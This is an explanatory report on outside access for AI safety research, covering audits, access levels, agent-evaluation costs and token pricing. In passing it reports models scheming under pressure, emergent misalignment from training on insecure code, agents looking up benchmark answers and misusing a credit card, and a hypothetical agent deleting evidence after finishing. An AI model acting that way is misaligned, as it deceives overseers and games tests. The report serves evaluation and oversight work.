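# How consolidation and higher AI prices would change independent safety research access

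## Who studies AI safety from outside the companies, and what access they use

Independent safety research is the study of AI models' risks by people who do not work for the models' developers. These researchers work at universities, nonprofits and similar research organisations, and government institutes. They study whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, whether it deceives its users, and whether its developer's safety claims hold up. Companies run similar tests and publish some of the results when they release a model. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how to report flaws in AI systems, argues that outsiders improve on this testing because many more people can look for problems, they bring expertise the company's staff may lack, they have no stake in the results, and they can respond quickly to new problems.

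Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations study AI safety from outside the companies. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that these groups published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. For 154 of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, which a count of public documents would miss.

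Nearly all of this research depends on access that somebody else controls. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Weights are the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its replies. Outsiders usually reach a closed model through an API, a paid online connection for sending text and getting replies. The company bills by the token, a unit of text that averages roughly three quarters of an English word. Other developers publish their models' weights for download, and anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models, look inside them and alter them.

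### Auditing, red-teaming and replication

Auditing means checking a model or a company against a claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says auditors should also hold companies to outside standards, because a company that claims very little is easy to verify.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, did an audit of this kind in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had published a risk report arguing that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report and non-public material from Anthropic, and found the argument weak. The argument relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility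 that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it ultimately agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

A simple pass or fail would have hidden that useful result. METR's verdict on the next report, from August, was mixed in a different way. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

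Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, specialises in scheming, where a model covertly pursues a goal that its developers or users did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model that its developer saves during training. In an earlier study, from December 2024, Apollo strongly nudged six leading models to pursue a goal, and several proved capable of scheming. Such a result shows that a model can scheme under pressure, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

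Replication means repeating a published result. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that further training on insecure code made OpenAI's GPT-4o give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Later that year Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with other harmful training data in three families of open-weight models, some with only half a billion weights. Replication also guards against developers publishing only their best runs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that independent replication needs stable access, meaning that the same model stays available after the developer releases a newer one. The other two kinds of work can sometimes do without stable access.

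### From black-box access to documents and staff

Researchers can learn more when they can see more of the model and the company behind it. Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Brundage and colleagues give a longer list that also includes company records and conversations with employees. The table combines the two.

| Access | What the researcher gets | What it is good for |
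|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's replies, sometimes with its written reasoning | Finding misbehaviour and ways around safeguards |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals as well, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token | Less noisy measurements, better-aimed tests |
| White-box | Full access to the model's internal activity, plus the ability to train it further | Finding hidden capabilities, tracing behaviour to its causes |
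| Documents and logs | Training records, internal test results, system logs, incident reports, board minutes | Checking what the company says about its own practices |
| Staff | Interviews, meetings, casual conversations | Learning what the documents leave out |

Black-box access, in which testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, varies widely. An outsider who tests the commercial product meets safety filters that can hide what the underlying model can do, and rate limits may prevent the outsider from collecting enough replies for a statistically sound result. An evaluator who has an agreement with the company may instead get a version that seldom refuses requests, which gives a far better chance of finding a dangerous capability. Charnock and colleagues worry most about missing such capabilities and argue that deeper access makes this less likely. They cite experiments in which testers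 who could see a model's internal state attacked it more effectively than testers who could only query it.

How long access lasts also matters. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the longest category in Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy is more than 20 business days. An evaluator can run existing tests in a few days, but designing new ones for a particular model or finding out why a test gave an odd result takes longer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that is, and Charnock and colleagues offer their levels as a way to define it.

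Even full access to a finished model doesn't let outside researchers study every risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Studying those risks requires access to the company's documents, logs and employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems.

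### The three supply routes and who can cut them

Access reaches researchers by three routes: APIs, open weights and negotiated agreements.

API access is the easiest kind to get. A researcher opens an account and pays by the token, or applies for credits, which are prepaid use that a company or public programme gives away. *After the Award* (2026) examined ten such credit schemes for academics, from OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and public bodies. Credits lower the researcher's bill but do not provide deeper access to the model. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* notes that the offer does not address a central request from people who study AI itself, for access to weights and training data.

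A provider can technically withdraw API access at once, because the model runs on the company's machines. If the company closes a researcher's account or retires the model, the researcher can no longer run it. Any advance warning depends on the company's policy or a contract.

Open weights are much harder to withdraw than API access, because a developer can't disable a copy stored on a university's own disks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited, as evidence that legal terms offer little practical control after publication. This makes misuse harder to prevent, but it also lets researchers keep using the same model from year to year. Open weights are also the only way most outside researchers can do white-box work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some research on alignment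 and on models' inner workings needs direct access to weights, which an API does not provide. It adds that nobody can reproduce the training itself without the training data and code.

A developer can still stop publishing model weights. Researchers would keep the models they have, but those would fall further behind the leading ones each month. Once they have the weights, groups that own their chips don't depend on anyone else, but groups that rent chips still depend on the cloud company's prices and the length of the lease.

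Researchers can get most of what the lower half of the table lists only by negotiating with the company under study, which sets the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes six weeks of work on site, from early December 2026, with a handful of models and a selection of internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff, may request redactions, and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the cost of computing. This kind of access therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's consent and hardly at all on the price of tokens.

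Access of this kind usually ends on a date set in the agreement, and the company can decline to renew it. The company can also show an evaluator evidence and then prevent its publication. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose the redactions, which gives readers some protection, but they still cannot check the reasoning. Law has begun to make access more secure in some places, and Illinois now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But as of July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) still described safety testing as depending on companies' willingness to take part.

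### Who uses which route

University groups rely mainly on APIs and open weights, which a doctoral student can start using without asking a company for permission to study its models. Few groups have standing agreements with developers. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments use only public information and publicly accessible products.

The specialist evaluation organisations depend much more on negotiated access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a November 2026 programme that places outside assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire within the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports a similar arrangement with METR. These groups also use public models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal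 models, and METR tested these as well as publicly available models. *FLARE-AI* calls an evaluator working under contract to a developer "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for fully independent evaluators. Several of these organisations do both kinds of work, sometimes on the same model.

Government AI safety institutes are scientific offices that also work largely by agreement with companies. Before 2026, Lawfare counted ten such bodies, of which only the EU AI Office was a regulator. The others could ask for a model but had no regulatory power to demand one. Companies have often granted these requests. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British institutes among its outside testers, alongside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the near-final version.

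A shock to the AI market would therefore affect these groups differently. A university lab that pays by the token would pay more on its next invoice if prices rose. A lab that runs downloaded weights has more reason to worry about the cost of renting chips, and about whether developers could still afford to give their models away after a crash. For METR or a government institute, a merger could matter more than a price rise or a crash, because fewer companies would be left to grant access. The effect on each access route also depends partly on how much a safety study already costs.

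## What a safety study costs and how the bill follows the price

Many safety studies test a model as an agent, letting it work through a task of many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Each attempt at a task is called an agent run. Researchers usually take the tasks from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each answer. They also need a scaffold, the software that sends the model its instructions and carries out its commands. A study can need hundreds of runs per model, and a single run can use millions of tokens.

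### The cost formula

For one model, the cost is roughly:

> tasks × repeats × (fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) + hardware hours × hourly rate + grading + staff

The sum in brackets is the token bill for one run. OpenAI calculates its token charges with the same three-part sum. Researchers repeat each task because a model may succeed at it once and fail the next time.

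Fresh input is text that the model reads for the first time, such as the instructions or a file it has just opened. Cached input is text it has already read during the same task. Agents use a lot of cached input because the scaffold resends the whole history with every request. The provider stores the processed history for a while and charges much less to reuse it. Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning, and costs the most per token.

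Even at a steep discount, cached input can be the largest part of the bill. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) recorded the token use of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an agent. Cached input cost a tenth as much as fresh input, but it made up 91.5 to 97% of the input tokens and 44 to 70% of the cost. A provider could therefore raise the bill for an agent study considerably by reducing the cache discount, without changing the headline price. Some providers also charge extra for putting text into the cache. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists $10 per million tokens for a 30-minute cache on GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $8 for ordinary input. The formula leaves out this surcharge.

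Every run also needs a computer, usually an isolated one so that the agent can't do damage. This is often cheap. OpenAI rents out a small 4 GB machine for 12 cents per 20 minutes, so 800 one-hour runs would cost $288. Hardware costs far more when the task involves training AI models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a cost analysis from the EvalEval Coalition, gives the example of MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. Running the set once takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, which costs about $2,700 before adding the cost of tokens.

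Grading costs almost nothing when a short program can check the answer, but much more when a person or another model has to read what the agent did. Staff time includes designing the test, fixing it when it breaks and interpreting the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before the team wrote shared software for the job.

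Higher API prices raise everything in the brackets, and the grading cost too if a model does the grading. They don't directly change hardware or staff costs, so doubling the token price less than doubles the total. A university group may still struggle to pay. According to Hugging Face, academia does not currently budget research computing money for rigorous, repeated evaluations.

### What agent studies have cost

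Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is one of the best-documented examples of what a study costs. HAL tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the prices are from September 2025.

That money mostly paid for one attempt per task for each combination of model and scaffold. Hugging Face estimates that eight repeats would have brought the total to about $320,000. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. Princeton University's *HAL* page now lists 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models while it studies how reliably agents perform.

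Costs vary widely around the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports the cost of running one agent through all 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web search and reasoning. The median on HAL was $140 and the maximum was $2,829, before any savings from caching. The maximum reflects an expensive model and scaffold in 2025 and is a poor guide to a typical bill.

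PaperBench shows how much grading can add to the cost of an evaluation. An agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a judge checks the work against thousands of criteria. Hugging Face puts one evaluation at about $9,500 using OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long since surpassed. The agent's API use cost about $8,000, and grading by a smaller model cost $1,320. With o1 as the judge, grading would have cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, twice as much as the agent's work. OpenAI also made a version that skips running the agent's code. It costs less than half as much but doesn't test whether the replication works.

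The choice of scaffold can change the bill as much as the choice of model. Hugging Face describes a $22,000 comparison called Exgentic, which found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks. More recently, *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* reported that GPT-6 Astra cost at least $7.82 per attempt when it controlled every action itself, and $2.63 when the scaffold gave it a separate control system. The cost per success was $16.82 in the first arrangement and $4.99 in the second.

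A lab facing higher prices could save a lot by changing its scaffold, but this is risky in safety work. On HAL, general-purpose scaffolds cost less than specialised ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, but they usually scored worse. An evaluator who uses one to save money may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability when it only lacked good tools.

Costs per run in late 2026 are in the same range. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 70 questions about scanned US Treasury records, with three attempts at each. The 2,100 runs cost $3,218 at list prices, an average of $1.53 each, excluding fees for a document-reading service. Claude Opus 5.5 solved the most questions at $1.56 per run, while Grok 4.7 solved fewer than one in five at $3.55 per run.

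*ReproBench* (2026) is closer to safety research because its tasks involve reproducing software vulnerabilities. Its 369 runs used an average of 3.2 million tokens each, mostly cached, and cost an average of 89 cents, a figure that includes runs on two free models. Short tasks are far cheaper. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of construction-finance tasks, used about 50,000 input tokens per run, and 200 runs would have cost about $57 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.8.

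### Why test bills rise while tokens get cheaper

AI has become much cheaper for a given level of ability, but this has done little to lower the cost of testing the newest models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined old price lists with records of how many tokens models used on three tests of science, mathematics and coding. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running whichever model scored highest rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

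Both can be true because the leading models are larger and write out far more reasoning before they answer. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but the newest model needs 100 times as much computation, the test costs ten times as much. Across all the models in the data, the cost of a complete test stayed level or rose. The exact rate for the leading models is uncertain because it is based on only five to seven models per test. The analysis also leaves out newer agent benchmarks, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as "becoming prohibitively expensive".

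Falling prices help researchers who want to study a fixed level of ability and are willing to use whichever recent model provides it most cheaply. They help much less with a replication that needs the original model. A group that tests each new flagship model for dangerous capabilities may not benefit at all.

### Making tests smaller

Researchers can also cut costs by running only part of a test. This worked well for older benchmarks, in which a model answers thousands of separate questions. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a large suite of such tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Other researchers reduced a 14,000-question general knowledge test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. Many of the original questions separated the same strong models from the same weak ones, so most were redundant.

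Agent tests have far fewer tasks to remove, often only dozens or hundreds in total, and each remaining task still takes a complete run of many steps. Results also vary with the scaffold, so a small set of tasks that gives accurate results for one scaffold may give misleading results for another.

Ndzomga's method keeps only tasks that were solved in 30 to 70% of earlier attempts. It relies on a standard result in test theory, that the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of solving the task. That product is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time and 0.09 for one it solves nine times out of ten. The filter removed 44 to 70% of tasks, which Hugging Face reports as a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction.

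The shortened tests still ranked agents well, and the best selection methods put at least 90% of pairs in the right order. They were much worse at predicting an agent's actual score, especially with an unfamiliar scaffold. This seriously limits their use in safety research, which often needs to know how frequently something goes wrong rather than how agents rank. The filter would also discard the tasks needed to find rare failures, because a task on which models behave safely 98% of the time falls well outside the 30 to 70% band.

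In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to save money by stopping runs early. They trained two small statistical models on earlier agents' runs, one to estimate the chance of success and the other the chance of failure. When either estimate passes a set threshold, the software stops the run and records the predicted result. Across three benchmarks, this saved 13 to 26% of steps and up to 44% of input tokens, and changed agents' success rates by only one or two percentage points on average. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, lowering the threshold raised the saving in steps from 26 to 63%, but it also raised the average error from 1.1 to 4.1 points.

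EarlyEval could make routine capability tests cheaper, and researchers could combine it with a smaller set of tasks. But stopping a run early hides what the agent would have done next, so an agent that finishes its work and then deletes the evidence would count as a success.

Other methods avoid most of the runs. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicted scores on four agent benchmarks from about 100 ordinary questions, at less than 1% of the usual cost. The predictions were off by under four points on average and picked the better of two models about 85% of the time. This could help a group choose which models to test in full, but it can't replace a study of what agents do, because it produces no agent behaviour to study.

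### Sharing the logs

Many of these savings are possible only if someone else has paid for full runs and published the records. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, Johnson and Helm (2026) used public logs from 107 earlier systems to estimate a new system's score on SWE-bench Verified. With 20 random tasks, their best method was off by 4.3 percentage points on average, compared with 8.2 points for the success rate on those tasks alone. Using only the earlier systems' pass-or-fail results gave an error of 4.8 points, so most of the improvement didn't require the full logs. The full logs helped more when the new system had attempted only one task, cutting the error from 13 to 8 points.

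Researchers can also use logs themselves as evidence. Kapoor and colleagues published all of HAL's logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. When they searched some of these logs, they found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and using the wrong credit card to book flights. Anyone can now look for other misbehaviour in the same runs without paying to repeat them.

Hugging Face argues that companies, academics, auditors and journalists keep paying separately for overlapping tests. The EvalEval Coalition has created a common format for results, Every Eval Ever, so that groups can reuse each other's work. Hugging Face says that using each expensive result twice would save more than every compression method combined. It gives no calculation for this, and by its own figures, choosing tasks well can save at least as much on any one study. Sharing results has the advantage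 of losing no data.

Old logs provide no direct evidence about a model that came out last week, though. Publishing a test can also spoil it if the answers end up in a later model's training data. Princeton encrypts HAL's logs to make automated copying harder. Tambi and colleagues released only three of their 70 tasks with answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a group tests one model on 100 tasks, eight times each, for a total of 800 runs. Say each run uses 3 million input tokens, 95% of them cached, and 40,000 output tokens. The input figures are close to what *ReproBench* and the GPT-6 Astra study measured, but another study could have a very different mix of tokens.

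At $4 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output, one run costs:

> 0.15 × $4 + 2.85 × $0.20 + 0.04 × $20 = $0.60 + $0.57 + $0.80 = $1.97

At the list prices Tambi and colleagues used for Claude Opus 5.5, the 800 runs cost about $1,580, or $1.98 per run, which is not far from the $1.56 they measured. The table applies the same assumptions to some more expensive models, with prices from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

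| Model | Fresh / cached / output price per million tokens | One run | 800 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $0.20 / $20 | $1.97 | $1,580 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $0.20 / $40 | $3.37 | $2,700 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $0.40 / $40 | $3.94 | $3,150 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (cached price assumed) | $10 / $0.25 / $50 | $4.21 | $3,370 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $1.00 / $50 | $6.35 | $5,080 |

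The last two rows have the same headline prices, but the study costs 50% more on GPT-6 Astra because its cached price is higher. Without a cache discount, a run on Opus 5.5 would cost $12.80, more than six times as much.

Some researchers pay less than these prices. OpenAI takes 30% off background requests for customers willing to wait up to two hours, and 40% off for those willing to wait up to eight. These discounts suit grading, where each request is independent, better than agent runs. The average run in *ReproBench* took 48 turns, so it could last four days if the scaffold had to wait two hours for each reply.

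Flat-rate subscriptions can be cheaper still. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, paid $800 a month for subscriptions and got usage worth more than $15,000 at API prices in the first four weeks. But usage limits slowed their work, and one company repeatedly reset those limits in their favour. If companies withdrew such offers, a group that relies on them could see its costs rise much more than the change in list prices suggests.

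### What a doubled price removes first

If all three token prices doubled from the Opus 5.5 level, each run would cost $3.94, the current cost on GPT-6.2 Astra. A group with a fixed token budget of $1,580 could then afford only 400 runs, so it would have to cut the repeats from eight to four. With EarlyEval's savings on SWE-bench Verified, the same budget would cover about 580 runs.

Halving the number of runs makes the standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, √2 or about 1.4 times larger. For a success rate near 50%, it would rise from about 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points. This applies if the group only wants to know how the model performs on these particular 100 tasks. If the tasks are a sample from a wider range of situations, the standard error is:

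> √(variance between tasks / tasks + variance between repeats / (tasks × repeats))

Cutting repeats increases only the second term. That term may be fairly small, since Tambi and colleagues found that agents usually solved a task on all three attempts or on none. For estimating an average score, keeping all 100 tasks with fewer repeats is therefore usually better than keeping eight repeats of 50 tasks.

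Rare failures are among the first findings researchers lose when they can afford fewer runs. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 500, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing it at least once is 80% in 800 runs but only 55% in 400. If nothing goes wrong, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.4% after 800 runs, but only that it is below about 0.75% after 400. Repeats matter even more when the problem occurs in just one task. If the model misbehaves in a tenth of its attempts at that task, the chance of catching it is 57% with eight repeats and 34% with four.

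Fewer runs also make small differences between models harder to detect. When success rates are near 50%, two models need to differ by about five percentage points for the gap to be statistically clear with 800 runs each, and by about seven with 400. Even before any price rise, Tambi and colleagues' 210 runs per agent were too few to separate the top two agents, which scored 64.8% and 60.0%.

Running fewer repeats also makes consistency harder to measure. Hugging Face reports that an agent's success rate on one customer-service benchmark could drop from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. A study with four repeats can't directly measure success over eight attempts.

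Researchers could still measure large effects with fewer runs. If a model breaks a rule in a third of its runs, 400 runs are enough to measure the rate to within about five percentage points. The price increase would matter little for studies made up of short tasks, since the cost of 200 runs of *CFAgentBench* on Claude Opus 4.8 would rise from $57 to $114.

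## What sets AI prices and which way a shock would move them

Developers set token prices with businesses in mind, and independent researchers mostly pay the same rates. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use. Researchers therefore benefit when developers compete for those customers, and would probably pay more if that competition weakened.

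### From machine cost to token price

A developer buys or rents servers full of AI chips and pays for the electricity and buildings to run them. The basic cost of a token is:

> cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machines ÷ millions of tokens they produce per hour

Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and can produce 20 million tokens in that time. A million tokens cost $1 if the server is always busy and $2 if half its capacity goes unused. Servers are also more efficient when they answer many users at the same time, because the chips can load part of the model from memory once and use it for every waiting request.

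AI prices reflect the value of keeping machines busy. Google Cloud charges $4 per million input tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon at normal speed, $7.20 for priority service, and $2 for requests that can wait. Output costs more than input because a model processes a whole prompt at once but generates its answer one token at a time. *DeepSeek changed inference pricing*, which tracked 47 vendors for 44 weeks, found that output cost 3.84 times as much as input on average.

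Better software lowers the cost of serving a model by getting more tokens from the same machines. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the company's own model rewrote low-level code and helped reduce serving costs by 20%. The model's experiments also made token generation over 15% more efficient. Willison (2026) highlights one source of waste that OpenAI tackled, chips sitting idle while they wait for data. If both gains applied in full to OpenAI's small Luna model, they would have cut its cost by about 30%. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, so other savings or a lower profit margin must account for the rest.

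The developer also has to recover the cost of training, which stays the same however many tokens it sells. Competition limits how much of that cost it can pass on. Open-weight models put particular pressure on prices because any hosting company can download one and sell access without having paid to train it. *DeepSeek changed inference pricing* found that open models cost about 80% less than comparable closed ones on the same platforms.

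Customers can also switch easily. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that a programmer can often try a rival model by changing one setting. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) links the summer's cheaper models to customers leaving for Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. A researcher auditing Claude can't use DeepSeek's model instead, but still benefits if Anthropic lowers its prices to keep business customers.

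A lower token price doesn't always make a task cheaper, because newer models often use more tokens. TrustList's *Google opens Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers at $2 and $10* notes that Carbon uses more tokens than Gemini 4 Argon, which has the same token price. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, showing that the average price per token had fallen to 43% of its April 2026 level while total spending had risen. Some of the extra spending probably paid for more tasks, so these figures don't show whether each task became cheaper.

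### The price record in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly cut prices between June and October 2026. Google has since doubled the price of two leading models and scheduled the same increase for some smaller ones. The table applies these prices to the agent run from the earlier worked example, assuming that old and new models use the same number of tokens.

| Change | Old price (fresh / cached / output) | New price | Example run |
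|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 30 | $1 / $0.10 / $6 | $0.20 / $0.02 / $1.20 | $0.68 → $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, September 29 | $5 / $0.50 / $30 | $2 / $0.10 / $10 | $3.38 → $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, September 22 | $5 / $0.50 / $25 | $4 / $0.20 / $20 | $3.18 → $1.97 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, December 1 | $2 / $0.10 / $10 | $4 / $0.20 / $20 | $0.99 → $1.97 |
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, January 1, 2027 | $0.75 / $0.075 / $3.75 | $1.50 / $0.15 / $7.50 | $0.48 → $0.95 |

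Woolf reads the cuts as a tit-for-tat between OpenAI and Anthropic. On September 1 Anthropic cut the cached price on its Fable model by 75%. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other on September 22. A week later OpenAI halved the cached price of its new Sol model, matching Anthropic's discount. Competition from open-weight models probably contributed too. Woolf notes that without the July cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

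Google's prices are rising because introductory offers are ending. According to Google Cloud's price list, the lower Carbon and Argon rates were promotional, and customers received half their spending back as credits. Faisal (2026), in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, confirms that the higher rates took effect on December 1. The same kind of promotion applies to the three Flash models until the end of December. Google's separate Gemini API price page lists the same January increase for the 3.6 and 3.8 versions.

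An introductory price doesn't always go up. Anthropic planned to raise Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 for input and $10 for output to $3 and $15 on September 1, but cancelled the increase in August, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）*, a Japanese log of price changes. A research group budgeting for a year of testing should still use the standard price. The cost per run of a study on Carbon that began in November and continued into December would have doubled partway through, even though Google had announced the change in advance.

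Some increases are harder to spot in headline prices. From January 12, 2027, Google Cloud will charge $3.75 per million tokens to write text to the cache for Gemini 4 Neon, 25% more than the model's ordinary input price. Prices can also rise from one generation to the next. Google charges $0.50 per million input tokens for the preview of Gemini 3 Flash but $1.50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, found that flagship prices fell and then rose again over the three years to May 2026.

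The summer's price cuts did little to help groups that always test OpenAI's best model. The example run cost $3.38 in June on GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model at the time, and costs about 17% more on the current one, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Open-weight developers can raise their prices too. Forkast reports that DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Pro by up to 14 times in mid-August, to $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output. The new prices were still well below Anthropic's prices for Opus.

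### Whether companies sell AI below cost

*The Unsustainable Economics of LLM APIs*, a 2025 essay, compares API prices to Uber's early fares and argues that developers are temporarily selling at a loss to win customers. If that were true of API prices in general, researchers could expect large increases once investors stopped covering the losses.

Anthropic's accounts are strong evidence that the company as a whole does not sell tokens for less than they cost to serve. Kahn reports that it had $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers, which leaves about 85% of revenue after serving costs. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* treats this figure as an answer to people who doubt the business. The figure is an average across all products, so Anthropic could still lose money on some of them. It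 also predates most of the autumn price cuts, and OpenAI may have very different margins.

The blog Simian Words argues that the price of open models offers another test. Independent hosts have little reason to sell someone else's model at a loss, because customers can easily switch to another host, so their prices should be close to the cost of serving the model. These prices are a reasonable guide to hardware and power costs, although a host with patient investors could still underprice its service for a while. They don't reflect the cost of training, which the host doesn't pay.

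Margins are much thinner once the cost of developing new models is included. Sacra's investor-research profile *Anthropic* puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion and its operating loss at $567 million. Anthropic blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Price cuts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million from the previous quarter. The quarter's costs included roughly $2 billion for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

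If usage had stayed the same, a price increase of about 3.3% would have covered the operating loss, far less than the several-fold increase that the comparison with Uber suggests. The company's net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Those changes are unrelated to the cost of serving a token.

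The case that AI companies are subsidizing use is much stronger for flat-rate subscriptions. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could provide as much as $14,000 of use at API prices, or 70 times what the subscriber paid. But API prices include a profit. Anthropic's serving costs were 15% of its revenue. If OpenAI's were the same share of its API prices, $14,000 of use would cost about $2,100 to provide, and OpenAI would lose about $1,900 on that subscriber. It would break even on a subscriber who used about $1,300 at API prices, and many probably use less.

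The largest unpaid cost is the data centres. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) cites an estimate from Will Sommer of the research firm Gartner that AI companies would need nearly $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2029 to justify the investment. Developers could try to reach that figure by selling many more tokens, charging more for each one, or both. The estimate is a good reason to worry about a crash, but it doesn't show that today's API prices are below the cost of serving the models.

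### What hardware costs to rent

Researchers who run open-weight models rent chips by the hour. The MLE-bench example from Hugging Face implies a rate of about $1.50 an hour for one graphics processor, and larger models need several chips at once, each of them more powerful. Big developers instead sign contracts for whole data centres, and Anthropic's largest deals run for years. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes one with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can end with 90 days' notice.

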